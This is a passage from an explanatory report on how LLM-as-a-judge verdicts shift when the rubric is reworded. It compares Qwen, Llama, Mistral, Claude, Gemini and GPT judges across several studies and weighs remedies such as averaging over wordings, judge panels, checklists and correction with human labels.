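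The two Qwen3 models make a fairer comparison because they come from the same family. The larger one changed fewer scores in 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset and prompt change. But Li, Dou and colleagues never reran the original prompt, so the smaller model's scores may vary more even when the prompt stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated their prompts and found that Qwen3-8B changed 27.2% of its coherence scores on an identical prompt, compared with 2.4% for Qwen3-32B. The two studies used different tasks and servers, but that much variation between runs could account for the whole gap that Li, Dou and colleagues found.

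The next table gives their results for Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, listed in that order in each cell.

| Task | Changed after a rewording | Changed on a repeat | Loss in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 14.8% / 11.2% / 4.8% | 8.8% / 7.0% / 0.4% | 0.060 / 0.042 / 0.044 |
| Coherence | 44.0% / 42.4% / 29.6% | 27.2% / 22.0% / 2.4% | 0.168 / 0.204 / 0.272 |
| Relevance | 13.0% / 6.8% / 4.8% | 9.2% / 4.0% / 0.8% | 0.032 / 0.004 / 0.036 |
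| Preference | 23.1% / 13.1% / 4.6% | 17.3% / 8.8% / 0.4% | 0.065 / 0.050 / 0.027 |

(For relevance and preference, the loss counts only one order of the two answers, so it isn't exactly the difference between the other columns.)

Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude from the last column that size didn't predict stability in this family. The first column is more favourable to larger models, since a team that runs each prompt once would see fewer changed verdicts with each increase in size on all four tasks. Most of that reduction comes from lower noise, including fewer unreadable verdicts, which count as changes. Qwen3-8B gave unreadable output on 11.2% of preference calls and Qwen3-32B on none.

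Noise lowers the measured loss, and the two smaller models were very noisy on coherence, which may be why the larger models look more sensitive to wording in that row. Because of this noise, Bellibatlu and colleagues exclude both smaller models' coherence results, along with Qwen3-8B's preference result.

The same study allows cleaner comparisons between other developers' models, because every judge in the next table gave the same verdict on at least 93% of repeats.

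| Smaller or cheaper judge, then larger | Loss on factuality | Loss on coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.114, 0.048 | 0.332, 0.220 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.102, 0.080 | 0.330, 0.222 |
| Mistral Small, Mistral Medium | 0.114, 0.092 | 0.126, 0.086 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.044, 0.038 | 0.206, 0.162 |

The larger judge lost less in all eight comparisons. The 95% intervals overlap in every pair, though only slightly for the Llama models on coherence, and some pairs also differ in age and training. Size probably helps, but it is a poor guide for choosing between models from different developers, since Mistral Small lost much less on coherence than the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

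Which judge is steadiest also depends on the task. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-OSS-120B was the most consistent of five judges across prompt wordings when it checked whether answers were correct (a kappa of 0.85) and the least consistent when it decided whether a dialogue reply was interesting (0.15).

### GPT-5.6-sol on a safety policy

Weng and colleagues gave the flagship model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family the same agent-safety policy and rewrites as their four smaller judges.

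| Judge | Repeat noise | Excess flip rate, equivalent rewrites | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |

None of the three equivalent rewrites changed GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts more often than repeating the same prompt did. Even moving the exceptions, which had caused the most trouble for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, produced an excess over repeats of −0.8%. Switching from a strict to a lenient policy, however, changed 118 of its 200 verdicts, all from unsafe to safe. Weng and colleagues reasonably conclude that GPT-5.6-sol separates real changes from cosmetic ones better than the smaller judges do.

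It is less clear that GPT-5.6-sol is steadier because it is more capable. GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from the same company, is only 1.9 points behind, and neither model's excess is significantly above zero. GPT-5.4-mini's 1.1% excess is an average of 3.2% on ASSEBench and −2.9% on R-Judge, and under the second policy it lost its lead to Claude Haiku 4.5, whose excess was 0.5%. Weng and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-sol only under the first policy, so nobody knows whether its result would hold under the second.

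The method may also make noisy judges look steadier than they are. Weng and colleagues take the majority of three repeats as the reference verdict for each record. Suppose a judge calls a record safe 90% of the time under every wording. Two single runs then differ 18% of the time, but a separate run differs from the majority of three only 12% of the time. If they compared the rewrites with that majority, the excess flip rate for this record would be about −6 points even though the wording had no effect. GPT-5.6-sol's −0.8% could therefore hide a real effect of a point or two.

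Weng and colleagues found that 31% of GPT-5.6-sol's flips occurred on clear records under equivalent rewrites, and they take this as evidence that a more capable judge still fails. But 100 of the 150 records were clear and three of the five rewrites were equivalent, so if the flips had been spread evenly across records and rewrites, 40% would have fallen in that group. Noise alone could produce the 31%, and the judge may even have been somewhat steadier on the clear records.

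The 31% shows that the judge's randomness affects even cases on which people agree. If verdicts flipped about as often on these records as in the whole sample, that 31% corresponds to roughly 14 changed verdicts among 300, or 5%. More careful phrasing wouldn't prevent these changes, so a team that wants fewer of them would have to address the randomness itself.

### Newer models

Google's Flash models improved a lot between versions. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' results, the loss on coherence fell from 0.298 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the loss on factuality fell from 0.100 to 0.016. Noise can't explain the whole improvement on coherence, because the share of scores that changed after a rewording also fell by about half, from 31.2% to 16.0%.

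Newer judges are not always steadier. Llama 4 Scout is newer than Llama 3.3 70B but lost more agreement on all four tasks. Newer models can also be less consistent across repeats. On coherence, GLM-5.2 gave the same verdict on only 67.0% of repeats and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 74.2%, while Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, did so every time. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion about age, because the newer judges also differ in size, developer and training.

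*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* compares GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 on 400 examples with five wordings each, and argues that sensitivity to wording persists in newer models. The two models agreed closely on objective tasks (a kappa of 0.82) but much less on summaries (0.25). But this agreement doesn't measure how either model responds to a rewording, because two judges could disagree about most summaries while each gave the same score under all five wordings.

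The rewording tests with repeat runs cover models from Llama 3.1 8B to summer 2026 releases such as Qwen3.7 Flash, and include GPT-5.6-sol. None of the studies discussed here tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. The improvement in Gemini Flash suggests that these three will be steadier, but given the results for Llama 4 Scout, it is worth measuring them first.

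### Reasoning training and reasoning effort

The French company Mistral offers a reasoning-trained model, Magistral Small, alongside its ordinary Mistral Small. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested both.

| Task | Loss, Magistral Small | Loss, Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.140 | 0.114 |
| Coherence | 0.124 | 0.126 |
| Relevance | 0.088 | 0.114 |

The differences are small and don't all favour the same model. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because Bellibatlu and colleagues turned reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it. The comparison is therefore mostly between two kinds of training, rather than between judging with and without reasoning. They also requested both models by names that always point to the latest version, so the two may differ in age.

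Reasoning makes the effect of wording harder to measure, because the model samples a chain of reasoning before it reaches a verdict. On a borderline answer, one chain may mention a factual slip in the answer that another leaves out. Researchers often can't set the temperature to zero, because some providers fix it for their reasoning models. Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, had to run GPT-5.6 Luna at a temperature of 1.0. As with any noisy judge, there can then be a real shift in the acceptance rate even when the excess flip rate is low.

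Several recent studies compare the same judge at different reasoning settings, but none rewords a rubric. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran three small Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. They planted misleading cues in the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer, swapped the order of the answers, and padded the worse answer. The 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict about 91% of the time with thinking and 85% without. On padded answers, consistency was 83.5% with thinking and 73.9% without. These changes resemble attempts to mislead the judge more than edits to its criteria. Without repeat runs, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from lower noise.

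*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tests the effect of reasoning more directly, by varying both reasoning effort and the contents of the rubric. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, then graded all the answers at low, medium and high effort. Raising Luna's effort from low to high improved the marks its own answers earned by 0.143 of full marks, but the same increase when Luna was the judge moved the average mark it gave by only 0.001. Higher effort did make the judge more repeatable, with the standard deviation between repeated marks falling from 0.080 to 0.038.

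For 12 of the questions, Lin then removed the criteria and score levels from the prompt but kept the official answer. The judges agreed with one another as well as before (an intraclass correlation of 0.888, compared with 0.880). When Lin removed the official answer too, the correlation fell to 0.628, marks rose by 7.4% of full marks, and reasoning effort began to affect them. A judge with an official answer mostly has to compare two texts, which a cheap model can do. The choice of model and effort matters more when the judge has to decide for itself what a good answer is. However, deleting a rubric is a much bigger change than rewording it, and Lin had no human graders to show which marks were right.

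Turning reasoning on doesn't always make a judge more repeatable. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), researchers graded 400 code changes five times against fixed rubrics, and the results favoured running their judge with no reasoning over medium effort. They didn't compare the accuracy of the two settings. *RubricEval* (2026) reports that judges differed less from one another when they reasoned and assessed one criterion at a time. This closer agreement could reflect better judgement or a shared error, and it doesn't show how any one judge responds to new wording.

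Reasoning may also change verdicts on disputed cases without changing overall agreement. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios with thinking on and off. Overall agreement between the models was statistically indistinguishable in the two modes, but on the 21 scenarios that the models disputed, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Although the models weren't applying a rubric, the result suggests it may be worth testing borderline items separately when changing the reasoning setting. The amount of thinking also varied widely, from an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

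### Steadiness and obedience

A simple model separates the two requirements that Weng and colleagues set for a judge: steadiness under equivalent rewrites and obedience to real changes in the rubric. Suppose the judge accepts an answer when

q + gt + w > 0

Here q is how far the answer was above the pass mark under the old prompt, t is how much the edit relaxes the standard for that answer, g is how fully the judge applies the edit, and w is the effect of phrasing alone. A steady judge has w near zero, and an obedient judge has g near one. An equivalent rewrite has t equal to zero, so testing with such rewrites cannot measure g.

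Suppose an editor adds a sentence to the household rubric telling the judge to value a confident tone. If the judge always followed it, 12% of all verdicts would change from reject to accept, all on confident answers. A weaker judge follows it in half of those cases and also changes another 4% of its verdicts at random, evenly in both directions. A stronger judge follows it every time and changes nothing at random. The stronger judge would do better in a test with equivalent rewrites, but its acceptance rate rises by 12 points instead of 6. If the added sentence was a mistake, the stronger judge therefore adds twice as much bias to the labels.

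Some evidence suggests that capable judges make more use of what the prompt gives them. When Li, Dou and colleagues added a full-mark reference answer, GPT-4o changed 45.5% of its scores on BiGGen Bench and Qwen3-8B changed 36.5%, although GPT-4o had been much steadier when only the labels or order changed. Jayarao and colleagues gave judges with thinking turned off a written rubric for comparing answers on safety. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 84.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 84.2% to 95.3% for the 4-billion one, but fell from 47.8% to 44.0% for the 0.6-billion one. The two larger models would presumably have followed a bad rubric too.

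Switching from a strict to a lenient prompt changed more of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts than GPT-5.6-sol's. A model that changes more of its verdicts isn't necessarily judging more accurately.

A more expensive judge may also share the old judge's mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three inexpensive language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the judges' verdicts repeated its error, whereas independent mistakes would have matched about half the time. More expensive models from the same three developers also repeated those errors, and the main findings held when the inexpensive judges used high reasoning effort. A second opinion from a stronger model is therefore weaker evidence for a label than it may appear.

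Replacing the judge can change far more labels than rewording its prompt. Weng and colleagues gave four smaller judges the same original policy, and each pair agreed on between 63% and 88% of records. Equivalent rewrites of the policy also tended to change different records for different judges. For any two judges, fewer than 20% of the records that flipped for at least one flipped for both. A new judge may therefore be unsteady on different records from the old one. A team considering a switch should run both judges on the same items with the rubric it uses, and check the net shift as it would for an edit. It should then test the new judge with an equivalent rewrite and with a deliberate change of standard.

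## Reducing the effect of wording

A team that keeps its judge can try to reduce the effect of wording by averaging verdicts over several wordings, letting several models vote, replacing the rubric with a fixed checklist, or correcting the results against human labels. Which of these helps depends on whether the errors are random, biased in one direction on all subjects, or biased in one direction on a single subject.

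### Averaging over several wordings

Suppose people would accept 60% of a set of answers, and a judge accepts 61%, 64%, 66%, 68% and 71% of them under five equivalent wordings. A team that used only one wording would be off by 1 to 11 points. The average of the five is 66%, which is still 6 points too high.

If b is the lean that all the wordings share and wⱼ is the extra shift peculiar to wording j, the average over k wordings is off by

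b + (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ) / k

When the individual shifts are independent, the second term approaches zero as the team adds wordings, but the shared shift b stays the same. For example, an added instruction to value a confident tone would appear in every faithful rewording, so averaging would not reduce its effect.

Taking a majority vote across wordings can strengthen a judge's bias, because it makes the usual verdict more consistent whether or not that verdict is right. For example, if a judge wrongly accepts an answer with probability 0.6 under each of five wordings, independently, the majority wrongly accepts it with probability 0.68.

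*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper by Upwork researchers, compares ways of combining the scores from five wordings on three datasets with human ratings. The average score correlated with the human ratings at 0.54 or 0.55, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for the default prompt alone. Keeping a score only when more than half of the wordings agreed on it raised the correlation to as much as 0.63, but this rule drops the items without a consensus, which are probably the hardest. Using the average score for those items gave worse results than plain averaging on two of the three datasets.

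Running five wordings costs five times as much as running one, so the researchers trained a small text classifier to predict whether the first verdict would match the consensus, and ran the other four wordings only when it predicted a mismatch. They report that this method recovers 86% of full aggregation's decisions at about twice the cost of one prompt. It does worse on items where the five wordings reach no consensus (65%, compared with 79% for full aggregation).

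The cost estimate is probably too low for scores on a scale. The classifier correctly skips the extra wordings on 69% of the items whose first verdict is stable, and the researchers apply that share to all items:

0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 4.25 ≈ 2.0 calls

The figure 4.25 is the average number of calls for an item that needs aggregation. But on scales with more than two levels, the first verdict matched the consensus only 44% of the time. Given the classifier's published error rates, an item on those scales takes about three calls on average. Two calls is about right for yes-or-no questions, but there is less to gain from aggregation because 94.7% of first verdicts already matched the consensus.

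The researchers didn't compare five wordings with five runs of the same wording. They acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from repeated judging rather than from the varied wording.

### Panels of judges

Different models might not lean the same way, so a team could let several of them vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair also had labels from 100 people.

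Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors correlated and converted the average correlation, r, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

However many similar judges a team adds, this number can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, but independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge reached 71.8%, and on three other datasets it beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. However, a team needs human labels to find out which judge is best. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

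The judges' shared errors also leaned toward calling pairs contradictions. This mistake accounted for 51% of the confusions on items that all nine judges got wrong, although only 16.5% of the pairs were contradictions. Rewording the prompt for the whole panel left the number of effective votes at 2.2, and asking for reasoning lowered it to 1.9.

More accurate judges can be even less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy when judging pairs of answers, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. A panel of six strong models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8. But its majority verdict was right slightly less often than that of the three strong models (91.5% compared with 93.3%), because independent votes help less when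 more of them are wrong.

The number of effective votes can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues built a test in which judges that favoured a particular answer position failed together. As they added more of these failures, the panel's effective votes appeared to rise from 3.4 to 6.0 while its majority verdicts became less reliable.

The evidence conflicts on whether combining wordings or combining models helps more. The Upwork researchers found that combining wordings gave more reliable verdicts. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for online shopping, reports that 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, and that a new prompt added little compared with a new model family. Both findings could be right, because one model can repeat the same mistakes under several prompts, which makes its verdicts more consistent without adding independent evidence.

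A team can fit a formula that weights each judge's scores instead of taking a vote. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) gave each of ten judges a rubric for a quality such as truthfulness or clarity, then fitted formulas to predict overall preference scores. The best formula explained 57.8% of the variation in those scores, compared with 49.8% for a plain average of the judges. The researchers then simulated changes to the rubrics by raising, lowering or compressing the judges' scores. The plain average lost up to 40% of its explanatory power, while that of the learned formulas changed fairly little.

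Real edits to a rubric would be a harder test than the simulated changes, which kept each judge's ranking of the answers the same. A new sentence in a rubric can change that ranking. The preference scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, such as a child and a chief executive, rather than from people. A learned formula can reproduce any bias in the scores used to fit it, and may give almost no weight to a quality that matters. In this study, the harmlessness judge was among those that contributed least.

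### Fixed checklists and yes-or-no questions

A team can also try to settle how the rubric is interpreted before judging starts. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, by Hong, Yao and colleagues, describes RULERS, a system designed for this purpose. A language model first converts the rubric into a 20-item checklist, which stays the same for every answer. The judge marks each item absent, partly present or clearly present and quotes supporting text. A program checks the quotations where it can. Finally, a formula fitted on 200 human-scored examples converts the results to the human scale.

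With GPT-4o-mini judging student essays, chance-corrected agreement with human scores was 0.46 for the raw rubric and 0.71 for RULERS. Adding only the final conversion to the raw-rubric scores raised their agreement to 0.54, so the conversion can't explain the whole gain. On summaries, the difference nearly disappeared once both methods had the conversion (0.37 and 0.40). RULERS needed the human scores and used about two to four times as many tokens as a single prompt.

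The contribution of the fixed checklist itself is less certain. When Hong and colleagues had the judge interpret the raw rubric each time but kept the other steps, agreement fell by 0.02 to 0.07, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.05. Agreement stayed fairly stable when they reworded the rubric, though individual scores may still have changed.

When a rubric is converted into a checklist, much of the effect of wording probably shifts to how the checklist is drafted. Hong and colleagues converted each rubric three times. For summaries, the number of items that required a quotation from a single sentence averaged 11.7 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Reusing one of these checklists makes later judging more consistent, but another conversion of the same rubric might have produced different scores. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that a vague rubric can stay vague after conversion.

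Splitting a rubric into simple questions has had mixed results. Hong and colleagues compared CheckEval, an existing method that does this, with the raw rubric. Without any conversion to the human scale, CheckEval agreed with people better in 9 of 16 combinations of judge and dataset, but it did worse with all four judges on essays by learners of English.

The wording of small questions can also change the verdict. If an editor changes the household checklist's question "Is every factual claim correct?" to "Are the factual claims generally correct?", the answer with the wrong time limit for thawed chicken could pass, just as it could under the softened anchor. But the change affects only one question, so a reviewer can find and test it more easily. In a checklist of ten equally weighted questions, passing that question would add a tenth of the total score.

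A change to instructions that all ten questions share, such as what to do in doubtful cases, has no such limit. If it makes the judge say yes five percentage points more often on every question, the average score rises by five points. Yes-or-no verdicts also offer no general protection against wording effects. The agent-safety judges that Weng and colleagues tested changed their verdicts when only the phrasing of the policy changed.

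### Correcting the average with human labels

A random sample of human labels can measure a lean directly, whatever caused it. Suppose a judge accepts 66% of 10,000 answers, and people label 200 of them chosen at random:

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 108 | 24 |
| Judge rejects | 12 | 56 |

The judge accepted 132 of the 200 and people accepted 120, so the judge's rate is 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 points from the judge's 66% gives a corrected rate of 60%, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

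If the team had used only the 200 human labels, the margin would have been about 7 points, so this judge, which agrees with people 82% of the time, adds little. At 95% agreement, the margin would shrink to about 3 points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a different correction, based on the judge's error rates. If the judge accepts a share g of the answers that people accept and a share h of those that people reject, then

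corrected rate = (judge's rate − h) / (g − h)

In the example, g is 108/120, or 0.9, and h is 24/80, or 0.3. The corrected rate is (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.60, or again 60%.

The two methods give different results when the quality of the answers changes. Suppose people would accept only 40% of the next batch, and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge then accepts 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 54%. Subtracting the old 6 points gives 48%, while the formula correctly gives 40%.

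This flexibility reduces precision. In the first batch, the formula's margin is about 9 points, wider than with human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found a similar disadvantage for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of answers. On an easier benchmark, the correction did better than human labels alone. The correction is also more useful when a team can reuse the labels for many later batches.

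Human labels can reveal a judge's bias even when its agreement with human scores is high. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) constructs an example in which a student tests a plain-writing feature with a judge that rewards length. The judge detects no benefit because the feature makes answers shorter. The judge's agreement with human scores is a reassuring 0.83, but correcting the results with 15 random human labels for each version shows that the feature helps. The bias was built into the example, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

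These corrections fix a reported average but don't change the individual verdicts. At the rates in the invented sample, the judge still wrongly accepts about 1,200 of the 10,000 answers and wrongly rejects about 600. Knowing that the true acceptance rate is 60% doesn't help a team that trains a model on those verdicts.

### Why a correction may fail on another subject

Suppose the 6-point lean comes entirely from answers about medicines, which make up a fifth of the 10,000. The judge's acceptance rate is then 30 points too high for medicines and correct for every other subject. Subtracting 6 points from every subject's rate corrects the overall rate, but it leaves the rate for medicines 24 points too high and makes the rate for every other subject 6 points too low.

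*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much a judge's quality can vary between subjects. Mistral Large marked answers to exam questions with known correct answers. The difference g − h, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.40 for Gemma 3's mathematics answers and 0.09 for its biology answers. A correction fitted on the mathematics answers would therefore use badly wrong error rates for biology.

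Fiedler's main test reused error rates across two models instead of two subjects, which fails for the same reason. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but 12.7 points behind in the raw verdicts. Correcting both models with one set of error rates widened this gap to 33 points. The formula divides the gap by g − h, here about 0.38, so it can magnify the gap but can't change which model is ahead. A subtraction-based method with separate labels for each model correctly showed Gemma 3 ahead, but overestimated its lead at about 14 points.

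Teams can estimate a judge's error rates separately for each subject. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) extends its correction to judges whose accuracy varies across the data. Separate estimates need more labels, and the team has to deliberately select examples of rare subjects to label.

### Which remedy fits which fault

The simplest way to reduce noise is to run the judge several times and average the scores. Rewording the prompt each time without changing its meaning requires no extra runs and also reduces the effects specific to one wording. A panel of models can do this too, but it is harder to maintain.

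If the judge is too lenient or too strict on most answers, the team should first look for the cause in the prompt. For instance, if most of the examples in the prompt are accepted answers, the team can easily rebalance them. If the team finds no cause, a correction estimated from a random human-labelled sample is enough for a benchmark average. Training labels need a remedy that changes the individual verdicts, such as a new pass mark or a conversion of the judge's scores to the human scale, followed by another audit.

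Correcting a bias that affects only one subject requires labels from that subject. Averaging over wordings will usually preserve the bias, the judges on a panel may all have it, and a single correction for all subjects spreads the error to the others. Adding a second general benchmark isn't a reliable safeguard, since it didn't reduce the largest loss that Ding and colleagues measured. The team should rewrite the relevant clause of the prompt and test it both on the items it is meant to cover and on other items. Until the clause passes, people can label the items it covers, or the team can leave them out of the training data.
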